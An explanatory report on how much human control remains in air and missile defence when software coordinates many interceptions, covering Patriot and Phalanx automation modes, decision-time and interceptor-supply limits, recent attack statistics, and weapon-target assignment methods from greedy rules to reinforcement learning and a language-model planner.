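# Human control of air and missile defence when AI coordinates the interception of many targets at once

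## What happens between detecting a threat and intercepting it?

Air and missile defence systems are designed to stop aircraft, missiles and drones before they strike. They range from guns that protect a single ship at close range to missile batteries that cover a wide area. Most consist of radars that find and follow objects, a computerised command post that processes the radar data, launchers, and interceptors (the missiles or shells that destroy the target). *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of automation in 28 air defence systems, cites an estimate that 89 states operate such systems.

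Commanders direct these forces through command and control (C2), the people, rules and systems that put their orders into effect. When a single aircraft approaches, a person may have time to decide whether to fire. In a saturation attack, more weapons arrive at once than the defence can handle in the time available, and a person may not have time to consider each shot. What human control could mean in such an attack depends on which parts of the work people still do. Machines took over much of that work decades ago.

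### One missile, from detection to the check on the result

Militaries call the steps that end in an attack on a target a "kill chain". CNAS, a Washington think tank, also calls them a "detect-to-engage" sequence (CNAS, 2021). Detection, tracking and identification come first, followed by the engagement, which is one attempt to stop one target. The engagement runs from the decision to fire to the check on the result.

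Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, is a convenient example because the Army has published so much about it. *Operations and Training Patriot* (US Army, 1987) describes a version in which a firing battery has one radar, one control station and up to eight launchers with four missiles each. During the air battle, people occupy only the control station, where an officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles and a third soldier handles communications. Suppose a ballistic missile is heading for an airbase behind the battery.

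The radar detects the threat with nobody sitting at it. Operators have pointed the whole unit in the right direction and switched on the transmitter. The computer in the control station then runs the search, and electronics steer the beam while the antenna stays still.

The computer then combines repeated radar returns into a track, its running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. People contribute almost nothing at this stage because the work is rapid arithmetic on sensor data.

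Identification is harder. The software sorts tracks into classes such as friend, assumed friend, unknown and hostile, based partly on how the object flies and partly on "identification, friend or foe", a radio exchange in which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers a coded query. The crew may know something that the radar cannot measure, such as that allied jets are due home along this route. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, therefore assigns classification to the radar and leaves people to apply outside information and the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when they may fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that in 2003 Patriot units in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles.

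The next step is the decision to engage. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the software identifies which tracks are hostile and threatening, ranks them in the order the battery should engage them, and displays the result to the operators. Depending on the mode, the system then either fires automatically or waits for an operator's command.

Within the battery, the computer also selects the launcher and sends it the launch commands. One level up, a battalion post coordinates up to six batteries. Deciding which weapon engages which target, and when, is called battle management.

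During an automatic countdown to launch, the control station loads guidance data into the missile's memory. The radar picks up the interceptor after it leaves the canister and steers it to a point just short of the target. For the last stretch in the 1987 version, the radar illuminates the target, and the interceptor receives the reflection and radios its aiming error to the ground. The ground computer sends back a correction, and the process repeats until impact. A newer Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3, carries its own seeker and destroys the target by hitting it. No person could steer at these speeds, and the operator's one remaining power during the flight is to abort the missile.

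Finally, the battery evaluates and records the result. If the target is still coming and time remains, the crew or the computer can engage it again.

### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

Three terms describe a person's place in this sequence. With a human in the loop, the system fires only after a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the missile launches if that person does nothing. In fully autonomous operation, the system fires without anyone approving or supervising the engagement.

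Other writers draw these lines differently, which causes a fair amount of confusion. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, as quoted in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator supervises and can override it. That definition includes most systems with a human on the loop. Part of Bode and Watts's scale places a person who approves a target chosen by the machine *on* the loop rather than in it. They argue that at machine speed, approval shrinks in practice to a brief chance to refuse. This raises a serious question about how much an approval is worth, but equipment that requires approval still won't fire without it.

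The terms describe individual steps better than whole weapons. Patriot searches for targets, tracks them and guides its missiles without human involvement. Identification and engagement have separate automatic and manual settings, so a crew could in principle identify targets by hand and let the computer fire, or the reverse.

The level of control can also vary with the target. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, military technology journalist Kelsey Atherton quotes a later Army manual on Patriot. Crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, a rule meant to reduce fratricide, or mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces. Against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, crews can choose manual or automatic mode, and they typically choose automatic.

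Under this arrangement, how the software identifies a target determines how much control a person has over firing. The system needs human approval to fire at an aircraft it has identified correctly. If it mislabels the aircraft as a ballistic missile, it may fire automatically unless someone notices the error and intervenes.

### Automatic fire is decades old

The clearest early case is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy uses as a ship's last defence against missiles. The Navy first installed it in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file, the gun performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. In automatic mode, the computer program picks the threat, opens fire and determines whether it has destroyed the target, and an operator can override it. In manual mode, the program does the same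 work up to a "recommend fire" indication, and then a sailor fires. The gun shoots 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds of fire. Bode and Watts report that by 2017 manufacturers had produced more than 850 Phalanx guns for over twenty states.

Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, works on a larger scale, with long-range radar and missiles that can also defend other ships. In a 2026 paper for the US Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot among weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Aegis can therefore operate automatically, though the crew ordinarily authorises the shot.

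A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes the same choice in more detail for another shipboard system, the Ship Self-Defense System. That system's role can range from recommending that operators engage a threat to automatically firing weapons, jamming the incoming missile's electronics, launching decoys, or combining these.

The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 with the two engagement modes already described: semi-automatic, with a human in the loop, and automatic, with a human on the loop. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s built for nuclear war. Once Safeguard was authorised to fight, its computer ran the battle. He thinks that was reasonable at the edge of space, with little else in the sky and the highest possible stakes, but much less reasonable in the crowded lower airspace where Patriot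 operates. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

The 1991 Gulf War changed that. Patriot units faced Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, and these engagements were too fast and intricate for a person to take part in their details. Hawley's main complaint is about the mode's design more than its existence. He calls it mostly all-or-none, because operators can let the engagement logic proceed or stop it but have few points at which they can influence it as it runs.

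### What has changed since

Air defence units have long shared data. In 1987, a Patriot battalion already exchanged data by radio with neighbouring battalions and with headquarters. Networks now include a greater variety of equipment. An integrated air defence system, as Bode and Watts describe it, may pair short-range guns with long-range missiles and supply a weapon with target data from radars that belong to someone else. This widens the range of targets the defence can detect and hit. It probably also makes it harder for the operator to check a track, since the evidence behind it may come from sensors that the operator does not control.

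Cheap drones pose a different problem. Bode and Watts noted in 2021 that states and armed groups across the Middle East were building small, often slow-flying drones to strike from a distance, and cited media reports that Russian-made Pantsir systems had struggled to intercept such threats in Libya. One slow drone can leave a crew more time to respond than a ballistic missile does, but a large number of drones leaves less time for each and also uses up interceptors. A fully loaded Patriot battery of the 1987 type had 32 missiles ready to fire. If 40 drones attacked, at least eight would remain even if every missile hit, so a person or a machine would have to decide which drones to leave to guns or jammers and which to let through.

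The other change is machine learning, which air defence uses mainly to identify objects and draw up plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation contrasts it with the software in Aegis and Patriot, which follows fixed if-then rules that engineers can trace after an accident. A machine-learning system derives its rules from training data, and its performance can drop without warning on inputs unlike that data. The group calls such weapons a categorically new phase and wants Congress to regulate them. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, suggested more continuity in 2019, when he remarked that weapons of 15 or 20 years earlier already contained artificial intelligence as it stood at the time. The two views differ partly because Hill's use of the term also covers the older rule-based software. But the technical difference is real, and it matters most in identification,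 because an enemy has every reason to present the system with something unfamiliar.

### Automating a weapon, speeding a decision, coordinating a defence

Talk of "AI in air defence" often runs together three kinds of work that leave people in quite different positions.

Phalanx is an example of a single automated weapon. One gun mount carries out every step from search to kill assessment, and it protects the ship it stands on. A person decides when to switch it to automatic and can stop it firing. If two ships with Phalanx are side by side, both guns may fire at the same missile unless another system links them.

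A computer can also speed up a human decision without taking it over. The Ship Self-Defense System does this by merging detections from several sensors into one track, ranking the threats and showing the operator a recommendation. Patriot's semi-automatic mode helps its crew in a similar way. Each decision takes less time, but a person still has to make one for every target.

Coordinating many engagements means treating all the targets and interceptors as one problem. For example, two missiles might approach, one from the north and one from the south. Launcher A can reach either, but launcher B can reach only the southern one, which is closer. If the crew at launcher A looks only at its own screen, it will sensibly shoot at the closer missile. Launcher B then has no other target it can reach, and the northern missile gets through. A faster crew would make the same mistake, and so would an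 automatic launcher that ranked threats by distance. The right shot for A depends on what B can do, so the choice has to be made by a person or system that plans for both launchers. Mathematicians call the general version of this the weapon-target assignment problem.

A single defence can involve all of this at once. Patriot, for example, has an automatic mode, a display of ranked threats, and a battalion post that coordinates the batteries. The distinction still matters for the operator. In the example, a coordinating computer would ask the operator of launcher A to approve a shot at the farther missile while a nearer one was still coming in. The recommendation would look wrong from that one screen, and the operator would need to know the plan for the whole defence to see why it is right. Refusing the shot would change that plan for everyone else.

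## When do simultaneous targets outrun a person who must approve every shot?

A crew that approves every shot can keep up with an attack as long as each approval comes early enough for an interceptor to reach its target. Whether it does depends on how far away the radar detects the threat, how fast the threat flies, and how many others arrive with it.

### The time budget

The clock starts when the radar detects the threat and stops when the threat arrives. Some of that time goes to building a track and identifying the object, and some goes to the interceptor's flight. The person gets what remains:

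time to decide = (detection range ÷ speed) − time for tracking and identification − interceptor flight time

In an illustrative case with invented numbers, twenty missiles appear together 30 km away, flying at 300 metres per second, so they will arrive in 100 seconds. Tracking and identifying the whole group takes 20 seconds, and an interceptor needs 30 seconds to fly out, which leaves 50 seconds for decisions. An operator who needs 10 seconds per target can approve five shots, and the other fifteen missiles get through. At 5 seconds per target, the operator can approve ten.

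The example favours the defender because it assumes that every interceptor hits and that radar data reach the crew without delay. *Coalition Air and Missile Defense* (McFeely, Giachinta and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, points out that passing data between allied networks also takes time, and that some threats leave a country only seconds to respond. If sharing the data took 10 seconds in the example, the slower operator could take only four shots instead of five.

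The result also depends heavily on the assumed 10 seconds per decision. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, Grigoraș and Mușat argue that manual work is already too slow against drone swarms. They write that operators of current anti-drone systems examine each radar track by hand and trigger each weapon separately, which can give a swarm time to slip through. Their argument is plausible, but they give no measured decision times to support it.

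Their remedy is to have people confirm that a target is hostile and let the machine choose the weapon and fire it. That would shorten each human decision without removing it. If confirming the target took 6 of the 10 seconds, one operator could handle eight missiles instead of five, still far short of twenty.

### Why more operators only partly help

Four operators who can each approve five shots have enough time for all twenty missiles, but they need a way to divide the work. If all four start with the most urgent missile on a shared display and work down the list, they will fire twenty interceptors at the same five missiles.

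Giving each operator a quarter of the sky prevents the duplication but can leave targets uncovered. Suppose eleven missiles come through one quarter and three through each of the others. The busy operator stops five of the eleven. Six get through, while the other three operators have nothing to do for the last 20 seconds.

Shared radar data can lead two operators to fire at the same missile, even when they have divided the work sensibly, because one missile may show up as two tracks. McFeely and colleagues note that fusing raw radar returns produces fewer duplicate tracks than combining each country's finished tracks. As with launchers A and B, the crew needs both more people and a plan that covers all the shots.

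### Why the queue grows

Real attacks often arrive as a stream instead of all at once. If targets arrive faster than the operator can handle them, the number waiting keeps growing:

number waiting = (arrivals per second − decisions per second) × seconds elapsed

Suppose a new target appears every 5 seconds and the operator takes 10 seconds to decide on each. After one minute, twelve targets have appeared and the operator has decided on six, so six are waiting. After two minutes, twelve are waiting.

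Suppose each target must also be approved within 50 seconds of joining the queue. The operator turns to the first target at once, the second waits 5 seconds, and each later target waits 5 seconds longer than the one before. The ninth waits 40 seconds and is approved just in time, at 50 seconds. If the operator keeps taking targets in order of arrival, the tenth is approved 5 seconds too late, and each one after that is later still. Skipping targets whose deadlines have passed would let the operator approve about half of the later arrivals in time.

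A queue can also form when the average rate is manageable. An operator who handles six targets a minute can easily deal with twenty spread over an hour, but if the attacker times all twenty to arrive in the same minute, most get through.

Working faster is also risky. Grigoraș and Mușat warn that overloaded operators make more mistakes, and a mistake can let a missile through or kill a friendly crew. In 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E jets over Kuwait. A human on the loop avoids the queue of shots awaiting approval but faces other limits on attention.

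### Drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles

The time budget varies greatly between weapons. The table applies the same 20 seconds of tracking and 30 seconds of interceptor flight to four kinds of threat. The ranges and speeds are again illustrative round numbers.

| Threat | Radar sees it at | Speed | Time until arrival | Time to decide | Decisions at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
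| Propeller drone, flying low | 20 km | 50 m/s | 400 s | 350 s | 35 |
| Jet-powered drone, flying low | 20 km | 125 m/s | 160 s | 110 s | 11 |
| Cruise missile, flying low | 20 km | 250 m/s | 80 s | 30 s | 3 |
| Ballistic missile | 150 km | 1,500 m/s | 100 s | 50 s | 5 |

A low-flying weapon stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is fairly close. A ballistic missile climbs high, so radar can see it from much farther away, but it travels so fast that the crew gains little time. Slow drones are the only case in the table where one person could approve dozens of shots. The defending weapon's reach may lower that number in practice, because a gun crew with plenty of warning must still wait for the drone to come within range.

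Advance warning from other countries can get crews to their consoles in time, but it doesn't identify which track to shoot at. McFeely and colleagues report, for example, that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates shared intelligence about Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel before it began.

Russia's use of jet-powered drones offers a rough comparison. Ukraine's air force published separate counts for them on three nights in November 2026, reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Air defense downs 126 of 141 Russian drones*, UNN's *Russian Federation attacked Ukraine with ballistic missiles; 87 of 113 drones neutralized* (2026) and UA.News' *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026). Over the three nights, defenders stopped 166 of 242 jet-powered drones (69 percent) and 148 of 152 other drones (97 percent). The counts were preliminary, and some drones were still in the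 air. A shortage of time could explain the gap, but the counts don't show that decisions were the slow part, because a faster drone is also harder for a gun to hit and for a slow interceptor to catch.

### When interceptors run out first

The supply of interceptors can be the bottleneck, though everything so far has assumed that people are. In the earlier example of twenty missiles and four operators, suppose the operators divide the work perfectly, so they can approve twenty shots in time. The battery has only twelve interceptors ready to fire, so at least eight missiles get through. If the operators halved their decision time to 5 seconds, they could approve forty shots, but at least eight missiles would still get through. The same would be true if a computer decided instantly.

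Guidance can run out in the same way, because a ground radar can steer only a limited number of interceptors at once. Suppose interceptors are plentiful but the radar has four guidance channels, each busy for the 30 seconds of one flight, and the last useful shot leaves 70 seconds after detection. The battery then engages eight missiles whether decisions take 10 seconds or are instant. With 10-second decisions, the crew can launch four interceptors at second 30 and four more at second 60. With instant decisions, it can launch four at second 20 and four at second 50, but the channels don't come free again until second 80, which is too late for another launch.

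The number of targets a defence can engage is the smallest of four numbers: the targets present, the decisions people can make in time, the interceptors ready to fire, and the interceptors the radar can guide in flight. Faster decisions let the defence engage more targets only when the number of decisions is the smallest of the four.

There is one partial exception. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, independent of the others. A crew without time to fire again after a miss may launch two at every target, which gives a 96 percent chance of stopping each one and uses twenty interceptors on ten targets. A crew with more time can fire one, check the result, and fire the second only after a miss. This gives the same chance of stopping each target but uses about twelve interceptors on average for all ten.

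Faster decisions leave time for a second shot at more targets. In the original example, with enough interceptors and guidance channels, four operators taking 10 seconds per decision could leave time for a second shot at only four missiles. At 5 seconds per decision, the number rises to twelve, ignoring the time needed to check each result. Faster decisions can therefore make a limited stock of interceptors last longer, but they do not help once the launchers are empty.

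### What recent attacks reveal

The wartime figures below give a sense of scale. The Emirati figures come from the country's defence ministry, as reported in The Media Line's *UAE Tallies 189 Ballistic Missiles and 941 Drones Since Iran’s Retaliation Began* and Kurdistan24's *UAE Says Iran Has Launched 205 Missiles and 1,184 Drones*. The Ukrainian figures come from Ukraine's air force, as reported in The Independent's *Russia bombards Ukraine with its biggest attack of the year so far* (2026), Mishra's *Russia fired nearly 1,000 drones at Ukraine*, and AP's *Russia reports one of the biggest Ukrainian drone attacks on its soil*.

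| Attack in 2026 | Drones stopped | Missiles stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on the UAE, 4 March | 121 of 129 | 3 of 3 ballistic | The Media Line |
| Iran on the UAE, 6 March | 109 of 112 | 9 ballistic (number fired not stated) | Kurdistan24 |
| Russia on Ukraine, one night in February | 412 of 450 | 38 of 71, various types | The Independent |
| Russia on Ukraine, one night in March | 365 of 392 | 25 of 34 | Mishra |
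| Russia on Ukraine, one night in June | 174 of 189 | 3 of 7 ballistic | AP |

These are the defenders' own counts, and both governments have reasons to report success. Attackers' losses can be even harder to interpret. In November 2026 Russia said it had intercepted 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one attack, according to AP's *Russia says its air defenses intercept over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026). Nobody can calculate the leakage, the number of threats that got through, without knowing how many drones Ukraine launched.

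The totals are a poor measure of decision time, mainly because they cover a whole day or night. UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with a missile; 144 of 163 drones neutralized* (2026) describes a count that ran for 14 hours, an average of one drone every five minutes across the entire country. If the drones had come evenly spaced and within reach of one battery, a single operator taking 10 seconds each could have approved a shot at every one. But they didn't come that way. Some crews may have faced a dozen at once while others saw none, which a national total doesn't show.

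The three Ukrainian nights in the table hint that a shortage of decisions was not the main problem. If it had been, the share of drones stopped should have fallen as the attacks grew, but it stayed at about 92 or 93 percent whether Russia launched 189 drones or 450. The share was lower, between 72 and 89 percent, on the three November nights, when Russia launched fewer than 150 drones a night but many were jet-powered. Speed seems to have mattered more than numbers, though the June attack came five months before those in November, and the routes and defences may have differed.

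A high interception rate also doesn't prove that people approved the shots. Patriot crews typically choose automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so success against them may reflect how well the software works. Many drones are never shot at. In one attack with 537 drones, decoys and missiles, Ukraine's air force said it had shot down 249 and that another 226 had disappeared, probably because of jamming, according to TRT World's *Russia launches biggest aerial attack on Ukraine*.

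### The evidence for a shortage of interceptors

The evidence that interceptors are running short is much stronger. McFeely and colleagues write that an international coalition in the Red Sea defeated most of the Houthi movement's constant attacks, but fired expensive missiles at cheap weapons to do so. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* similarly reports that American forces more widely can handle the current volume of threats but increasingly rely on expensive missiles. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, expects swarms to overwhelm current defences soon and wants systems that choose the right interceptor automatically. On this account, interceptor supplies are already strained, while making decisions fast enough is mostly a problem for the near future.

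The 2026 Iran war made that strain visible. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that the American stock of Patriot interceptors fell from 2,330 before the war to 1,030 at the April ceasefire (AP, *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles*, 2026). Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the estimate had fallen to between 759 and 827 by late July. The estimate for THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, was 234 to 278, down from 452.

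*US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the military has used nearly four-fifths of its THAAD interceptors and about half of its Patriots. That implies fewer THAADs and more Patriots left than CSIS estimates. The Pentagon says it has everything it needs. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that restoring either stock will take three years or more.

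America's allies face the same problem. Fox News' *More Than 90% of Iranian Missiles Intercepted* cites a report by JINSA, a pro-Israel policy institute in Washington, which estimates that Bahrain may have used as much as 87 percent of its Patriot missiles, and the UAE and Kuwait about 75 percent. According to the report, Iran moved from large barrages to smaller, more frequent attacks that gradually deplete the defenders' stocks. Smaller salvos give a crew more time for each decision, so this tactic makes sense only if the attacker thinks the supply of interceptors is a greater weakness than the crew's decision time.

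A national stockpile can shrink while the launchers at a given base stay full, so none of this means that a battery ran out of missiles during an attack. The shortage has instead led to rationing. In the AP report, CSIS suggests that American forces may fire fewer interceptors at each incoming weapon, which slightly raises the chance of a miss. *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle* (Winkie and Cohen, 2026) cites an NBC News report that American commanders have begun to let Iranian projectiles fall on unpopulated parts of their bases. In June 2025, by contrast, a Patriot unit defended a mostly empty airbase in Qatar. Humans still decide what is worth an interceptor, but commanders can do so before an attack, when they have more than 50 seconds.

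## How does coordinating many interceptions differ from deciding faster?

When interceptors are scarce, the damage depends on how the defence divides them among targets as well as on how quickly it fires them. A crew or a computer can divide them badly at any speed.

### The weapon-target assignment problem

Weapon-target assignment asks which weapons to send at which targets so that the least value survives. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, trace it to Manne's *A Target-Assignment Problem* (1958), which dealt with destroying enemy targets in general. In air defence the targets are the incoming weapons, and the value of each one is the harm it would do if it got through. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives a standard form of the problem:

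minimise Σᵢ aᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

- *i* stands for a target and *j* for a type of weapon.
- *aᵢ* is the value of target *i*.
- *pᵢⱼ* is the kill probability, the chance that one weapon of type *j* destroys target *i*. The target therefore survives that weapon with probability 1 − *pᵢⱼ*.
- *xᵢⱼ* is the number of weapons of type *j* that the defence sends at target *i*. It must be a whole number, and the defence can't send more weapons of any type than it has.
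- Π means "multiply these together for all the weapon types", and Σ means "add these up for all the targets".

The result is the expected leakage measured by value, or the average loss if the same attack happened many times.

Suppose target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 8. Interceptor 1 kills A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.7. Interceptor 2 kills A with probability 0.7 but B with probability only 0.1, perhaps because B is at the edge of the interceptor's range. If the defence fires both interceptors, it has four possible plans.

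| Interceptor 1 fires at | Interceptor 2 fires at | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 8 | 8.6 |
| A | B | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 | 9.2 |
| B | A | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 5.4 |
| B | B | 10 | 8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 2.16 | 12.16 |

A crew that takes the best single shot first will fire interceptor 1 at A, which cuts the expected loss by 8. Interceptor 2 can then cut it by another 1.4 at A or by 0.8 at B, so the crew fires it at A too. That leaves an expected loss of 8.6, while the best plan leaves 5.4. A computer that made the same two choices in a millisecond would leave the same expected loss as the crew.

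As with launchers A and B earlier, the best plan looks wrong from one console, here because B is both less valuable and harder to hit. If the operator of interceptor 1 overrides the plan and fires at A, the loss is at least 8.6 whatever interceptor 2 does. If the operator refuses to fire, the loss is at least 11.

Coordination matters even when all the weapons and targets are alike. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, studied identical interceptors launched in a single salvo at identical threats. He proved that spreading the interceptors as evenly as possible minimises the average number of threats that get through. For example, suppose 20 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8, are launched at 20 threats. If one interceptor is assigned to each threat, 4 threats get through on average. If each launcher picks a threat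 at random, the average is about 8.8, because some threats are targeted by several interceptors and others by none. The launchers can fire at the same moment in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to coordination.

### Why the problem grows so fast

With two interceptors and two targets, a person can check all four plans by hand. With 20 of each, there are 20²⁰ plans, or about 10²⁶, because each interceptor can be assigned to any of the 20 targets. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than three billion years to check them all. Adding one more interceptor would multiply the number of plans by 20.

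A huge number of plans doesn't by itself make a problem hard. If each of the 20 targets must get exactly one interceptor, there are still more than 10¹⁸ plans, but the Hungarian algorithm (1955) can find the best one without checking them all. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, note that the algorithm's running time grows only with the cube of the problem's size, so doubling the number of interceptors and targets makes it take about eight times as long.

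The Hungarian algorithm requires that each pairing of interceptor and target can be scored separately, which is no longer possible once several interceptors can go to the same target. In the example, interceptor 2's shot at A is worth 7 if interceptor 1 goes elsewhere, but only 1.4 if interceptor 1 also fires at A.

Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that this general version is NP-complete. The term applies to yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a plan with an expected loss of 5.4 or less?" Anyone can check a proposed plan quickly by doing the arithmetic, but finding one that meets the target may take far longer. No known method is guaranteed to answer every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A method that did this for one NP-complete problem could be adapted to all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one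 exists.

This is a statement about the hardest cases. It doesn't rule out solving the problems that a real air defence is likely to face.

### Exact optimisation

Exact methods find the best plan and prove that no other plan is better. The usual approach is branch and bound, which discards whole groups of plans without checking each one.

In the example, suppose the computer has already found the plan with an expected loss of 5.4. It then considers the two plans in which interceptor 1 fires at A. To get an optimistic estimate, it assumes that interceptor 2 could fire at both targets at once. The expected loss would then be 0.6 from A and 7.2 from B, or 7.8 in total. Neither plan can do better than this estimate, and 7.8 is worse than 5.4, so the computer can discard both without checking them individually. With 20 interceptors and 20 targets, ruling out one target for one interceptor removes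 20 to the power 19 plans.

These methods now solve much larger problems, and solve them faster. Before *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2007), no exact method could reliably handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. The paper's methods solved problems with up to 80 of each and came close to the best plan for 200 of each within a few seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports a method that scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop, and that also finds exact answers in seconds to problems that used to take hours.

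These are computing tests, and the basic formula leaves out factors that matter in a battle, such as when each target comes within range. Still, calculating which weapon should engage which target probably no longer limits a defence against the hundreds of drones and missiles in a large attack on Ukraine.

Norkin shows how to solve the problem with standard software. The product in the formula makes the problem difficult, so he takes logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. That leaves one curve for each target, showing how its expected loss falls as the defence commits more weapons. He replaces each curve with connected straight segments, using as many as the desired accuracy requires. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem that commercial and free software has solved for decades.

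His version also lets a commander add rules, such as a minimum chance of stopping a particular target. These rules can raise the expected loss. In the example, if the commander requires at least a 90 percent chance of stopping A, the computer must assign both interceptors to A, because neither can achieve that alone, and the expected loss rises from 5.4 to 8.6. The commander may have good reasons to accept this, for instance if A is heading for a hospital. The computer can calculate the increase in expected loss but can't determine whether the rule justifies it.

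This kind of optimisation can also advise a crew without firing any weapons. *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats* describes a ship-defence decision aid that uses integer programming, a form of optimisation with whole-number choices. The aid runs on an ordinary laptop and could run continuously to give the operator recommendations in real time.

### Greedy rules and waiting for results

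A greedy rule builds a plan one shot at a time. It picks the shot that reduces the expected loss most, updates the value that remains, and repeats until the interceptors run out. Mammadov and colleagues cite a version from 1959. Greedy rules are fast and easy to follow, but they never revise an earlier choice, which is why the crew in the example ended up with a loss of 8.6.

Greedy rules do much better when the interceptors are interchangeable. If interceptor 2 were identical to interceptor 1, the greedy rule would send one to A and the other to B, leaving a loss of 4.4, the lowest possible. The rule fails in the original example because only interceptor 1 has a good chance against B, and the rule uses it on A.

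In shoot-look-shoot, defenders fire, check the result and fire again at the surviving targets. Faster decisions can make time for another round, as the time budget showed, but someone still has to choose how to divide the interceptors among the targets in each round.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, compared several ways of coordinating interceptions. In their model, the defender fires a fixed number of identical interceptors each round, and some threats are harder to kill than others. They considered three goals: clearing the attack quickly, maximising the chance of stopping every threat by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible on threats that an earlier shot has already destroyed.

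For attacks of two to seven threats over two rounds, Chen and colleagues calculated the best possible policy as a baseline. The best greedy rule for each goal came within 1 percent of it on average. Spreading the interceptors evenly over the surviving threats, without considering how hard each one was to kill, came within 15 percent. Random assignment did worst. They also simulated attacks of 10 to 30 threats over three rounds, where calculating the best policy would have taken too long, and found a broadly similar ranking.

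Spreading shots evenly across threats can work well, and this is useful for human control because a commander could state the rule in one sentence and a crew could see whether the computer was following it. When threats differ greatly, though, the rule can waste many shots on those that are easy to stop.

A greedy rule considers only the current round, so it can use too many interceptors on easy threats. Suppose one threat is easy to kill, another is hard, and the defence has several rounds. The best first round may send all but one interceptor at the hard threat, because a later shot will probably kill the easy one if it survives. Chen and colleagues constructed attacks with many easy and many extremely hard threats in which a greedy rule's chance of stopping everything is a vanishingly small fraction of a better policy's. Such attacks were not typical of their tests, but an enemy who knew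 the rule might try to create one.

All these results assume that the defender can tell reliably after each round which threats have been destroyed. The model also requires the defender to use every interceptor available in a round, so a different model would be needed for a battery that holds missiles back for the next wave.

### Planners that learn

Every method described so far is classical optimisation, not machine learning. Much of what companies and officials call AI for battle management could also be classical optimisation.

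In reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning, software repeats a task in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour to earn a better score. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated 50 drones attacking three zones of different value, defended by four weapons that had to turn, aim and recharge. At each step the software received the drones' approximate positions and the state of the weapons, then assigned each weapon a target. Over 80 million training steps, it lost points whenever a drone hit a zone, in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the zone's value.

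Across 500 simulated attacks, the trained software allowed an average of 40.70 percent of the maximum possible damage. The baseline, a hand-written rule that ranked drones by explosive power and distance from valuable zones, allowed 52.14 percent. The software also kept its weapons on target and firing more of the time.

A reduction of about a fifth is substantial, but Palmas compared the software only with this rule and with random choice, so the test doesn't show that learning beats a good optimiser. The zones and weapons also stayed in the same places throughout, and a planner trained on one layout may do worse on another.

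Palmas intends the software to support decisions, with a person approving or changing its recommendations. That would be hard in the battle he simulated. The fastest drones start about 125 metres from the centre of the nearest zones and fly at 30 metres per second, so they could arrive in about four seconds. The four weapons could together fire up to eight times a second. Before the attack, a person might choose which zones mattered most, but they could hardly approve each shot during it.

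Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center tried a large language model instead. Their program writes a text description of the battle every few moments. The description lists the distance and closing speed between each interceptor and target, the time until each target arrives, the value of each defended site and the current plan. The program then prompts gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to list which interceptor should chase which target. It checks the format of the answer and prompts the model again if the format is wrong. After repeated errors, it uses a classical solver.

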